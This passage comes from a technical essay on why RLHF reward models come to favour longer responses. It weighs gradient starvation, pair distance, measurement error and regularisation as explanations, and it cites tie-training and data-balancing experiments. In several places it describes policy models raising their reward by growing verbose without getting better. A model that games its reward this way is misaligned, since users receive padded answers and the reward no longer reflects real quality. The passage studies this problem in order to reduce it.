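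Hong and colleagues also used a reward model with a milder penalty to train a small language model. Its answers were 39% shorter than those of a model trained with the ordinary reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate was slightly higher (9.0% versus 8.4%).

When Xie and colleagues tried the same penalty on their Gemma model, Reasoning accuracy on RewardBench fell from 75.41% to 74.40%, while NormBT raised it to 80.71%. NormBT helped more with subtle errors, whereas the penalty helped more with resistance to style, although the evidence on style comes from different models and datasets. This suggests that the neglect of close pairs and the preference for elaborate responses are partly separate problems. Reweighting pairs by something other than distance can reduce the preference for elaborate responses. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) weighted each pair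 by its estimated effect on RM-Bench losses, which raised Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6% but cut Easy accuracy from 87.6% to 73.6%.

### How this differs from gradient starvation

A pair loses influence in gradient starvation because the model has already fitted it using another feature, whereas in the pair-distance account a close pair produces only a small update from the first step, even when its residual is near 1. The main objection to starvation was that length predicts the label too poorly to reduce residuals by much. This objection doesn't apply to the pair-distance account, because a feature can increase the distance between two responses without predicting the label.

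The effect should fade with enough training, however, because changing a pair's weight does not change the margin that minimizes its expected loss. A model that could fit the correct probability for every kind of pair would reach the same solution with or without NormBT. Pair distance therefore matters mainly when training is short, as it usually is for reward models, or when the model cannot fit all the pairs well.

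Distant pairs have more influence than close ones. A separate effect occurs within each pair, where the update is largest along whichever feature differs most. This second effect is the advantage of highly available features already described as simplicity bias. NormBT corrects only the first effect, because it multiplies the whole update for a pair by one number.

In the example where every chosen response is 4 units longer and 1 unit better, all the pairs are the same distance apart. NormBT therefore gives each pair a weight of about 1, and the model's weights on length and quality still grow in a 4:1 ratio.

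NormBT can reduce reliance on length only if some pairs have similar lengths. Suppose that in half the pairs the responses differ by 4 units of length and 1 unit of quality, and in the other half they are equal in length and differ by 1 unit of quality. As before, length agrees with the label 60% of the time and quality 75%. At the start of training, the average push is 0.20 on the length weight and 0.25 on the quality weight. NormBT changes these to 0.12 and 0.40, because the pairs with equal lengths count about four times as much as the others. The benefit would be much smaller if nearly all pairs differed greatly in length, which may be one reason Hard accuracy rose so little.

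### Do length differences increase the distance?

Pair distance can explain length bias only if differences in length make up a substantial part of the distance between hidden states. Xie and colleagues did not measure this. Their reasoning pairs are consistent with the idea, since the two programs in a pair can be almost the same length, but the programs also contain almost the same words.

The most direct evidence comes from Fein and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states of reward models to tell verbose correct answers from concise ones. For a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI, the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. When they removed the single direction it relied on and trained a new classifier, the AUC fell to 0.509, close to chance. In a much smaller model the AUC fell only from 1.000 to 0.770,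 so length affected more than one direction there.

Making an answer longer therefore moves the final hidden state, often mainly in one direction. But AUC measures how well two groups separate relative to their spread, and a small shift can separate them perfectly if it is consistent, so the result doesn't show how much of the total distance comes from length. To find out, researchers could use RM-Bench to compare the distance between concise and detailed versions of the same correct answer with the distance between a correct and an incorrect answer in the same style. They would need to measure both before and after reward training, because training itself pushes responses apart.

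*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) offers weaker evidence from a language model trained to reason. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many simpler features. The features most active in responses under 1,000 tokens clustered separately from those most active in responses over 8,000 tokens, most clearly in the middle and later layers. But harder problems tend to need longer responses, so these clusters may partly reflect difficulty.

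In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the rejected response's hidden state from the chosen one's for about 550,000 preference pairs. Without measuring length, they found the directions along which these differences varied most, which contribute the most to the distance between responses. They then used each of the top 100 directions on its own as a reward model.

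In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the direction with the most variance did best on RewardBench overall. For Reasoning, however, the 33rd direction did best, with an accuracy of 82.1%, compared with 75.9% for a final layer trained in the usual way on the same hidden states. For Chat-Hard, the fourth direction reached 66.0%, compared with 46.7%. The hidden states thus contained information about reasoning that the ordinary final layer had not fully used, in a direction that contributed relatively little to the distance between responses. The pair-distance account would predict this, but Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 directions using the test results, which exaggerates the gain. The pattern was also weaker in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the direction with the most variance did best on Reasoning.

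## The statistical account: a clean cue can beat a noisily measured one without any training effect

Simplicity bias, gradient starvation, the maximum-margin account and pair distance all explain length bias by the way networks train. The statistical account doesn't depend on any such training effect. If a reward model can measure length exactly but quality only roughly, the best available prediction of the label uses both, so any training method that finds this prediction will give length some weight.

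### What measurement error does to a regression

Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem. Random error in an input pulls that input's weight towards zero. This effect is known as regression dilution, and the psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904. For example, a single reading measures a patient's usual blood pressure with some error, so a study that relies on single readings will underestimate how strongly blood pressure predicts strokes. If the study also includes age, which correlates with blood pressure, its estimate of age's effect will include some of blood pressure's effect.

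The same can happen with preference pairs. Let $q$ be the difference in true quality between two responses, taken in random order, and let $\ell$ be the difference in length. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The labels depend only on $q$, but the model has to work with a reading $\hat q = q + e$, where the error $e$ has variance $v$ and is unrelated to quality and length. The best linear prediction of $q$ then has the weights

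$$w_{\hat q} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\rho^2+v}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{\rho v}{1-\rho^2+v}.$$

If all these variables are normally distributed, the best weights for predicting the label are in the same proportion. The table shows the results for $\rho = 0.5$. The standardised weight is the effect of increasing the reading by one standard deviation. It allows a fairer comparison with length because a noisy reading varies more.

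| Error variance | Weight on the reading | Standardised weight on the reading | Weight on length | Correlation of the score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

A model that measures quality without error gives length no weight, even though longer responses tend to be better. With an error variance of 4, length has the larger weight even after standardising. The two standardised weights are equal at a variance of 3, where length and the model's reading of quality each have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. In general, length gets the larger standardised weight exactly when it correlates more strongly with true quality than the model's reading does.

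The bias would look worse in tests that edit a response. In the last row, a real improvement of one standard deviation in quality raises the score by only 0.16, while one standard deviation of extra length raises it by 0.42. Length counts for 2.7 times as much as quality in a model that makes the best possible use of its inputs.

The last column gives the best score's correlation with length, which is $\rho/R$, where $R$ is the score's correlation with true quality. Since $R$ is below 1 for any imperfect model, the score always correlates more strongly with length than true quality does. WorldPM found that models' choices tracked length more closely than human votes did, but this does not prove a training defect. The statistical account also predicts that the excess should shrink in larger models if they measure quality more accurately, and it did tend to shrink.

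None of this harms predictions on new pairs that resemble the training data. Predictions get worse when the relation between length and quality changes, and RLHF changes it by design. A language model that learns to write longer answers without making them better will get higher scores, even from a reward model that was as accurate as possible on its training data.

### Noise in the labels has a different effect

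Random labeling errors would not produce length bias, though people often attribute it to "noisy preference data". If annotators pick the wrong response in a random quarter of pairs, every weight in a least-squares fit falls by half. In the middle row of the table, 0.43 and 0.29 become 0.21 and 0.14, and their ratio stays at 1.5. The logistic loss behaves similarly when features are normally distributed, though the common factor is different. The model becomes less confident but ranks responses in the same order.

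Label noise can still matter indirectly, because it increases the number of pairs a model needs to learn a complex quality rule, as the compression account predicts. The errors may also favour long answers, for instance if tired annotators reward an impression of effort, and then the labels themselves contain a preference for length. But purely random label noise cannot explain why a model with plenty of data prefers the wrong feature, so the noise has to be in what the model can extract from the response.

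A rough calculation for PRISM shows how much reliance on length this could justify. Length correctly predicts about 57.7% of the labels, and Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models reached 65% accuracy after one epoch. If the labels are always right and the variables are normal, these figures imply correlations with true quality of 0.24 for length and 0.45 for the reward models' scores. With the best use of the available information, one standard deviation of length would then count as much as about 1.3 standard deviations of true quality, and the scores would have a correlation of 0.53 with length.

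If a fifth of the labels are wrong, the same accuracies imply that the model measures quality better than it seems to, and length should count for only about 0.6 standard deviations of quality. The expected correlation between score and length hardly changes, at 0.55. A good model would therefore show a correlation of roughly 0.5 on such data, so a correlation of that size is little evidence of whether the model relies on length too much.

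### Reliance that more data does not remove

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They asked what a linear model would learn from unlimited preference data, which rules out a small sample or unfinished training as the cause. Their analysis concerns DPO, but for a linear model it also applies to the Bradley–Terry loss.

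Near the start of training, when margins are small, the residual is approximately $\frac12 - \frac{m}{4}$. Putting this into the gradient and setting its average to zero gives a simple equation for the weights. For one quality feature and length, now taking each difference as chosen minus rejected, the solution for length is

$$w_\ell = \frac{2\left(E[q^2]\,\mu_\ell - E[q\ell]\,\mu_q\right)}{E[q^2]E[\ell^2]-E[q\ell]^2},$$

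where $E$ denotes an average over pairs and $\mu_\ell$ and $\mu_q$ are the average differences in length and quality. Nothing in the formula depends on the number of pairs.

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator mean spurious bias. It is positive whenever chosen responses are longer on average. If length is unrelated to quality, the two responses always differ in length by 1, and the longer one is chosen 57.7% of the time, then $\mu_\ell$ is 0.154 and the weight is 0.31, the same as the justified margin calculated earlier for such labels. The second term, which they call correlation leakage, comes from the correlation between length and quality. They prove that if either source is present, the weight on length is "generically" nonzero, meaning it vanishes only if the two terms cancel.

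The theorem's exception, where the terms cancel exactly, holds if the labels depend only on quality, the model sees quality directly, and the average difference in length is proportional to the difference in quality. The first row of the table shows this case, with zero weight on length. The terms also cancel if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model on visible quality features, because the fitted model can match the true rule without using length. A model therefore need not rely on shortcuts in these cases, although a post about the work, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, and its discussion suggest that it will do so even when the labels perfectly match true quality.

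Measurement error prevents the cancellation. If the model receives $\hat q$ instead of $q$, the difference between the two terms in the numerator is proportional to $\rho v$, so the model still relies on length as long as $\hat q$ is noisy and length correlates with quality. This makes the theorem much more relevant to reward models, which never receive quality directly as an input.

The simulations by Moya and colleagues are partly consistent with this. In one linear experiment, the labels depended only on quality features that were correlated with the shortcuts. The weight on the shortcuts rose at first and then drifted downwards, as expected if its final value is zero. In another, the annotator's choices also depended on the shortcut features, so the labels justified some reliance on them. A third is harder to reconcile with the algebra. Its labels depended only on quality, yet accuracy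 stayed just below chance when the correlation reversed, even with up to 50,000 pairs. That simulation limited the size of the weights, which can create reliance on a correlated feature, though probably not enough to explain the result.

They also trained a small neural network on features that a random nonlinear function had mixed, so the network had to learn to recover quality. When they reversed the correlation between shortcuts and quality, its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. This fits the errors-in-variables account if the network never recovered quality cleanly, but it fits simplicity bias equally well.

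Moya and colleagues split the drop in performance under new conditions into an estimation term, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which more data does not reduce. If only length shifts, the average loss changes, to first order, by half the weight on length times the change in $\mu_\ell$. With the weight of 0.31 from above, a complete reversal of the length preference would increase the average loss by about 0.048, whereas using length had lowered it by only 0.012.

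### Training on ties

If the training distribution causes a reward model to rely on shortcuts, changing that distribution should reduce the reliance. Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in shortcut features, and randomly labelling one response in each pair as chosen. The loss function stays the same.

Random labels on ties penalise confidence. Suppose a model gives the longer response in a tie a margin of 1. When the label agrees, the residual is 0.27 and the update increases the weight on length, but when the label disagrees, the residual is 0.73 and the update reduces the weight by more. On average, these updates shrink the margin towards zero, and if the responses are truly equal in quality, the model can do this only by relying less on the shortcut. Soft labels of 0.5, which the developers of Command A used for ties, have the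 same average effect.

In the simplest case, the ratio of the new shortcut weights to the old ones is at most

$$\frac{a}{a+(1-a)k},$$

where $a$ is the fraction of ordinary pairs and $k$ is the variance of the shortcut in ties divided by its variance in ordinary pairs. If 30% of the data are ties and $k$ is 5, the weights fall to about a third. The proof requires a condition on how the features interact, which excludes ties that would strengthen the shortcut's pull on the model.

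Moya and colleagues tested ties on a language model by fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend one of two hotels. Attributes such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as lobby size and building age had a 0.99 correlation with the hotel's value in the training data. The table gives accuracy on new pairs. "Informative" ties are pairs of hotels with nearly equal value but very different irrelevant details. The figures for other ties come from the post about the work.

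| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With other ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A correlation of 0.99 is an extreme test because, by the rule from the worked example, such a shortcut should get the larger weight as soon as the error variance in the model's reading of quality exceeds 2% of the variance in quality. Even so, the model trained on ordinary pairs chose the better hotel 64% of the time when the details pointed to the worse one.

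Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92% with ties, but it should have fallen if the model had needed the shortcuts to make up for a poor reading of quality. In the worked example with an error variance of 4, the best predictor ranks 71% of pairs correctly, while the quality reading alone ranks 65% correctly. The hotel model apparently relied on shortcuts more than it needed to, which the statistical account does not predict. However, ties did not remove this reliance entirely, and price and distance are much easier to read from a text than the correctness of an argument.

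How developers make the ties should matter when the model's reading of quality is noisy. Suppose the worked example also includes as many ties as ordinary pairs, with the same variance in length. If each tie consists of two separately written responses, the model's errors on them differ, so training on the random labels also reduces the weight it gives to its quality reading. Length is then still worth 2.3 standard deviations of quality, compared with 2.7 without ties. If each tie is instead a response and a version rewritten to change only its length, the errors may be nearly the same and cancel, in which case the figure falls to 1.1. Counterfactual data augmentation also uses rewriting to make related changes to the training data.

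The ties also depend on someone judging the two responses equally good. In the comments on the post about tie training, one reader imagined a judge who looks more carefully than the original annotators but can still be fooled. A co-author of the post agreed that ties would then reduce reliance on what fools the annotators, but could not correct errors the judge shares with them. The post also considers picking the slightly better response in each near-tie instead of labelling at random. A judge with even a small preference for length would tend to pick the longer response, and training on those labels could increase the bias.

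### Choosing the most useful ties

Many ties have almost no effect, because the model already scores both responses equally. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues worked out which ties to keep when a developer can train on only some of them.

They measure reliance by the average squared contribution of shortcut features to the margin. For a linear model, they derive each tie's influence, which is how much adding the tie with a small weight would reduce reliance. The influence is the product of two factors. The first, $\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the tie's margin, measures how strongly the tie pushes on the weights. The second measures whether that push reduces the model's overall reliance once the remaining weights have adjusted. A tie can therefore increase overall reliance if its push weakens one shortcut but strengthens another.

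Computing influence requires gradients and the curvature of the loss, which take a lot of compute to obtain for a large model. Pure margin selection takes less compute and keeps the ties with the largest absolute margins. If the shortcut differences in ties are normally distributed and vary in the same way as in ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is its margin. A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5.

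For linear models, the predicted influence of a single tie differed from the observed effect by 4.2% overall and had the right sign in 99.8% of cases. Under reversed correlations, a linear model did as well with 100 ties chosen by margin as with about 300 chosen at random. A small nonlinear reward model gained about 7.5 percentage points when 500 ties were chosen by margin instead of at random.

The language-model experiments used the hotel task and a safety task in which the safe response was always better but usually contained more emojis. Under reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen by margin gave 92.1% accuracy on the hotel task, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. On the safety task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. The influence method takes more compute but did about as well as the margin rule on the hotel task and worse on the safety task, so the margin rule is good enough,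 at least in these tasks.

In both tasks, the researchers could change the shortcut while keeping quality the same. With real preference data, a reward model may give a supposed tie a large margin because one response is longer, or because one response is better and the judge missed it. The margin rule would select both kinds of pair, and randomly labeling pairs where one response is better would teach the model to ignore a difference in quality. Nobody seems to have tested how often this would happen.

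### When length carries information or people want it

Using ties means assuming that length should not affect the score when quality is equal. That may be wrong, since longer answers are often more informative. Moya and colleagues assume in their theory that changing shortcut features while holding quality fixed would leave people's preferences unchanged. Yet one of their examples of a spurious feature is annotators' preference for longer responses with the same content. They call such a feature spurious because developers do not want it to guide the model, even though it may influence the people labelling the data.

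Whether length is a shortcut thus partly depends on what developers want the reward model to measure. If it should predict annotators' choices, and annotators like length for its own sake, some weight on length is correct. Suppose annotators' preferences follow $q + 0.2\,\ell$. The best weight on length then rises by 0.2 in every row of the table, to 0.20, 0.49 and 0.62. Only 0.2 of each weight reflects what annotators want, and the rest compensates for the noisy measurement of quality.

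Preference labels alone cannot show whether people want length itself or something else that tends to accompany it. A model given only length and a noisy measurement of that other quality would learn the same weights in either case. Distinguishing the two requires pairs that differ in length but not in content. When Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs that differed mainly in length or another surface feature, people on average slightly preferred the version without the feature. This suggests that people value length mostly as a sign of content, at least for the kinds of padding in those pairs. Length would still help a reward model predict their choices on ordinary responses, but relying on it would make the model wrong about padded ones.

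The statistical account explains a penalty on length as easily as a bonus. In the worked example, the weight on length has the same sign as $\rho$. If developers select data so that longer responses are worse on average, the best predictor penalises length, as several recent reward models do.

### Regularisation can imitate measurement error

A model can behave in much the same way when its inputs measure quality without error but training discourages large weights. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied this in linear regression with many inputs. Half the inputs describe a core feature, such as a boat in a photograph, and the rest describe a spurious one, such as the blue background. The labels depend only on the core feature, plus random noise.

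To measure reliance, they replace the core feature with one from an unrelated example, keep the background, and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without regularisation, the expected covariance is zero because least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error. Label noise by itself therefore does not create a bias towards the shortcut.

Under ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared weights, reliance on the shortcut rises from zero as the penalty grows, then eventually falls once the penalty has shrunk the whole output. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, the penalty with the lowest error on new data of the same kind lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy on held-out pairs will therefore get a model that relies on the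 shortcut to some extent.

In the preference example, suppose the model measures quality exactly, quality and length still have a correlation of 0.5, and a ridge penalty adds 1 to the variance of each feature in the equations for the weights. The weights become 0.47 on quality and 0.13 on length. Length gets some weight because the penalty is on squared weights, so it is smaller when the weight is split between two correlated features than when it is all on one.

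If length is four times as large in the model's hidden state, the penalty on its contribution falls to a sixteenth, as in the earlier weight decay example. The best solution then has weights of 0.43 and 0.27 in the original units, almost the same as the 0.43 and 0.29 that resulted from measurement error with a variance of 1. Regularisation therefore reduces the weight on a feature that has a small effect on the hidden state, much as measurement error would.

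In Bombari and Mondelli's theory, a feature is simple if most of its variation lies along a few dominant directions. They tested this on photographs of boats and trucks by processing the backgrounds to spread their variation more evenly across directions. As the variation became less concentrated, a linear model relied less on the background, but its error on ordinary test images rose because boats usually appeared on blue water and the background had therefore been useful.

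A network can have this kind of regularisation without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide network with random, fixed hidden units makes nearly the same predictions as ridge regression. The implied penalty depends on how nonlinear the units are and falls as the number of training examples grows. With 2,000 examples and 800 inputs, a standard activation function implied a penalty of about 0.05 and produced noticeable reliance, while an almost linear one implied about 0.005 and produced almost none. Stopping training early has a related effect, which may matter more for reward models because they usually see each pair only once.

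### Is poor measurement the same thing as low availability?

A defender of simplicity bias could accept every calculation here and still object that the statistical account leaves the main question open, which is why the model measures quality so poorly. The account takes the poor measurement as given and explains only why the best predictor then uses length. But the text of a wrong proof contains everything needed to find the mistake, so a model that misses it has failed to do the necessary computation. On this view, saying that the model measures correctness noisily is another way of saying that correctness has low availability, and simplicity bias explains why the measurement is so poor.

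The two accounts would then describe the same fact at different levels. The ridge example supports this, since scale and measurement error had nearly the same effect on the weights. But their predictions can differ. If a reading is noisy because the network cannot compute correctness, it will stay noisy with more pairs of the same kind, whereas reliance on the clean cue that comes from small scale combined with regularisation or early stopping should fade as the data grows.

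The accounts also differ on what the hidden states contain. If the statistical account fully explains the shortcut, a reward model should already make the best use of the information in its hidden states. Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the usual final layer leaves some information about reasoning unused, though their method exaggerates how much. A fairer test would freeze a trained reward model, fit a new final layer to its hidden states on a very large set of new pairs from the same source, and compare how much the old and new layers rely on length. If they rely on it equally, the final layer is not the cause, and the remaining question is why the network computes quality so poorly.

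## Do reward models learn length first, and rely on it more than the labels justify?

The statistical account predicts that a reward model will rely on length only as much as its imperfect measurement of quality warrants. Simplicity bias and pair distance predict excessive reliance on length early in training, which then fades. Gradient starvation also predicts that length will hold back learning about quality, and the maximum-margin account predicts excessive reliance once a model has memorised its data. Testing what reward models learn first, and whether they end up relying on length too much, should help to distinguish these accounts.

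### Length in three preference datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-7B, an early open language model from Meta, on three datasets. WebGPT has about 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, labeled by human annotators. The Stack dataset has 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer labeled as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue responses generated by a language model, using different prompt instructions for the better and worse responses.

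The table gives their main results. They measured the correlation by sampling eight responses to each prompt, correlating length with reward within each set of eight, and averaging over prompts. The last column, which is not from their paper, uses the earlier calculation for PRISM to give the correlation that the best available predictor would show on these datasets at the same accuracy.

| Dataset | Longer response chosen | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Correlation for the best predictor |
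|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

Singhal and colleagues then trained language models against these reward models using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, they compared responses of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the length limit left responses little room to grow.

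Training with their length-only formula also worked about as well as training with the learned reward on the other two datasets. Models trained with the formula won 56% of simulated comparisons with the starting model on WebGPT and 59% on Stack, while those trained with the learned reward won 58% on both. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training with the formula did, but those answers won only 48% of comparisons, so the training must have changed more than length.

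### Why a high correlation is not enough

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues interpret these results as amplification, in which reward models turn a mild imbalance in the labels into a strong correlation with length. This is fair, but amplification can be the right response to weak evidence. In the earlier example, if a model could learn only length from WebGPT, its preferences would correlate perfectly with length and be right just 55.7% of the time, but it would not be relying on length more than the labels justified.

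*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for classifiers. If 75% of examples have the same label and the averages of the two classes are only half a standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier predicts the common label about 99% of the time, and any correction of this bias would make it less accurate.

The last column of the table is therefore a better benchmark than zero. The observed correlation is about what an ideal predictor would show on Stack, but well above that on WebGPT and RLCD. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, the benchmarks would rise to 0.52 for WebGPT, 0.56 for Stack and 0.63 for RLCD, though the last figure would require the RLCD reward model to be perfect. WebGPT is therefore the clearest case of excess correlation. Even there the comparison is rough, because it assumes normal distributions and the correlation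 comes from newly sampled responses, whose lengths may vary more than those in the dataset.

A more direct test would use held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Let $m$ be the model's margin in favour of the first response in a pair and $\Delta\ell$ how much longer that response is. Researchers could then fit

$$P(\text{first response preferred}) = \sigma(a\,m + b\,\Delta\ell)$$

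to the labels. If the model already uses length as well as it can, adding length to its margin will not improve the prediction, so $b$ will be zero. A negative $b$ would mean that the model gives length too much weight, and a positive $b$ too little. The test takes the model's measurement of quality as given, however poor it is, so it separates excess reliance from the reliance that the statistical account predicts.

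In the WorldPM experiments, Wang and colleagues fitted an equation of this kind, with length and three types of formatting, to control for style in their evaluations. On votes from Chatbot Arena and labels from GPT-4, the style terms improved the predictions more as the reward models grew and saw more data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models' declining preference for style. If they are right, the larger models gave style less weight than those votes and labels supported. However, the models were trained on Stack Exchange votes, so the result shows a mismatch between two groups of judges. It does not show whether the models relied too much on style relative to their own training data.

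How much a reward model should rely on length may also depend on how large the difference in length is. *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that annotators tended to weakly prefer the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. A reward model could match the average preference for length and still overrate extremely long responses, which is one reason *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* fits a flexible curve to the relation between length and reward.

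### What the training record shows

To investigate where the correlation came from, Singhal and colleagues did a separate training run of five epochs. They recorded each training pair's margin after every epoch and averaged the values from the second epoch onwards. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and counted how often the chosen response was longer. Most averages were close to zero. The chosen response was usually longer in pairs with strongly positive margins and shorter in pairs with strongly negative ones, so the model's confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, whether they were right or wrong. Singhal and colleagues suggest that reward models may depend too much on a small set of easy pairs that favour length.

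An ideal predictor would produce much the same pattern. If its scores correlate with length at 0.5, it will favour the longer response in about 88% of the pairs where its margin is two standard deviations from zero. This share is the same for correct and incorrect predictions, because an ideal predictor has already used all the information about the label that length provides. Confident mistakes that favour the longer response are therefore not evidence that a model relies on length more than the labels justify.

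The averages near zero are more informative. At a margin near zero the residual is near 0.5, so most pairs were still providing almost their full training signal after several passes through the data. Gradient starvation requires residuals to shrink, and the maximum-margin account requires the model to fit nearly every pair, but neither seems to have happened here. On WebGPT the margins also varied little between epochs, so they are unlikely to have averaged near zero by changing sign. Accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly by the fifth epoch, whereas the models of Verhoeven and colleagues memorised their data within three. Singhal and colleagues themselves propose that length bias emerges when reward models cannot learn clear features from most of their data, which is close to the statistical account.

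The record cannot show whether the model learned length first, because it omits the first epoch, when most of the learning happens, and averages the remaining epochs.

### Balancing length as a test of starvation

If length starves quality features of gradient, a reward model should learn more about quality when length no longer predicts which response is preferred. Singhal and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this, although they did not design it for that purpose. They grouped response pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer response was preferred in half the pairs in each group.

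They also tried two other changes to the data. One kept about half the pairs, which they describe as having low confidence in the training record. The other added 25% more pairs, each labelling a previously rejected response as chosen over a random response to a different prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT accuracy | WebGPT correlation | Stack accuracy | Stack correlation | RLCD accuracy | RLCD correlation |
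|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 70% | 0.55 | 80% | 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6% | −0.13 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 73.1% | 0.62 |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8% | 0.67 | 59.5% | 0.31 | 77.2% | 0.57 |
| With random pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 72.6% | 0.37 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing reduced accuracy on every dataset. Some loss was inevitable, because favoring longer responses still improved accuracy on the test sets. Under the same assumptions as before, subtracting the part of the original model's score that tracks length would leave an accuracy of roughly 60% on WebGPT and 67% on Stack. The balanced models scored 52.6% and 61.9%, so they apparently learned less about quality than the original models did, which is the opposite of what gradient starvation predicts.

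Smaller training sets explain part of this. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often means discarding at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in Stack and 26% in RLCD. Some of the models trained on altered data also took longer to converge. In addition, the experiment is a fair test only of a strong form of gradient starvation. Length is such a weak cue that it leaves nearly all of the training signal for other features, so removing it could not free much.

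The three datasets also gave different results. On WebGPT, with about 1,600 test pairs, the balanced model's accuracy was only about two standard errors above chance. A likely reason, which fits the statistical account, is that longer answers to open-ended questions contain more information, so balancing weakens the link between the labels and everything that accompanies length, including useful detail. If the original model had learned mainly from such cues, the balanced model had little left to learn from.

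On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared and the model still predicted well above chance. The balanced reward model was also better to train against than its test accuracy suggests. A language model trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and won 57% of simulated comparisons with one trained on the original reward model. Reward models could evidently learn quality features from these data, and length had added to those features more than it had suppressed them.

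RLCD is the hardest case to explain because the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though length no longer predicted the labels. In their simple forms, none of the five accounts predicts that a model will learn to use a cue with no predictive value. The model may have relied on helpful content rather than length, if that content happened to be more common in the longer of the eight sampled responses. Or it may have started with a preference for longer text from pretraining, which the balanced data did not remove. Rewriting responses to change only their length, as in RATE, would distinguish these two explanations.

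The random pairs provide the study's best evidence of excess reliance. They roughly halved the correlation between score and length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy on any dataset, so the original models could have tracked length less closely and still predicted as well. To rank a random pair correctly, a model has to identify which response answers the prompt, and length is little help. Length may even favor the wrong response, because the preferred response in each of these pairs lost its original comparison, while the other won a comparison for a different prompt, and winners are longer on average. However, the correlation can also fall because scores vary more for other reasons, even if the effect of length stays the same.

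Training on the low-confidence half should have helped if easy pairs were starving the rest of gradient, but accuracy fell everywhere and the correlation on WebGPT barely changed. This also halved the training data, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Whether a reward model favours longer or shorter responses depends on the labels, whatever causes it to rely on length too much. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, where a brief refusal is often the safest response, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Length was presumably just as easy to extract as before, so availability can help explain how strongly a model uses length, but not whether it rewards or penalises it.

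### A preference from about a hundred pairs

Availability should also affect how much evidence a model needs before it adopts a shortcut. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured this for formatting. They took about 71,600 pairs whose responses differed clearly in quality and deleted those that contained the format being tested, either bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs whose responses were identical except that the chosen one had the format. They trained each reward model from Llama-3-8B for one epoch and tested it on 200 new pairs whose responses differed only in format.

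| Added pairs, relative to the rest | Chose the version with bold text | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, spread over roughly 560 training steps. Marty and colleagues call a feature simple if a network can learn it from few examples, and by that standard lists are very simple. A comparable experiment with reasoning errors would show how many pairs a reward model needs to learn to detect them.

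This kind of result does not show that reward models rely on format more than the labels justify, though people often cite it as proof that reward models exaggerate biases in their data. In the training data, the format predicted the label perfectly wherever it appeared, so the labels justified as large a margin as the model could produce. The test also records which of two otherwise identical responses the model prefers, so even a tiny bonus for lists can decide the outcome.

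Starvation cannot explain the result either, because the responses in each added pair did not differ in quality, so format had no quality signal to starve. The pair-distance account also fits the result poorly. It predicts small updates from responses that differ only in format, because their hidden states should be similar, yet the model learned from them quickly. Formatting may move the final hidden state further than its effect on the text suggests, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this.

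### Does reliance match the skew in the labels?

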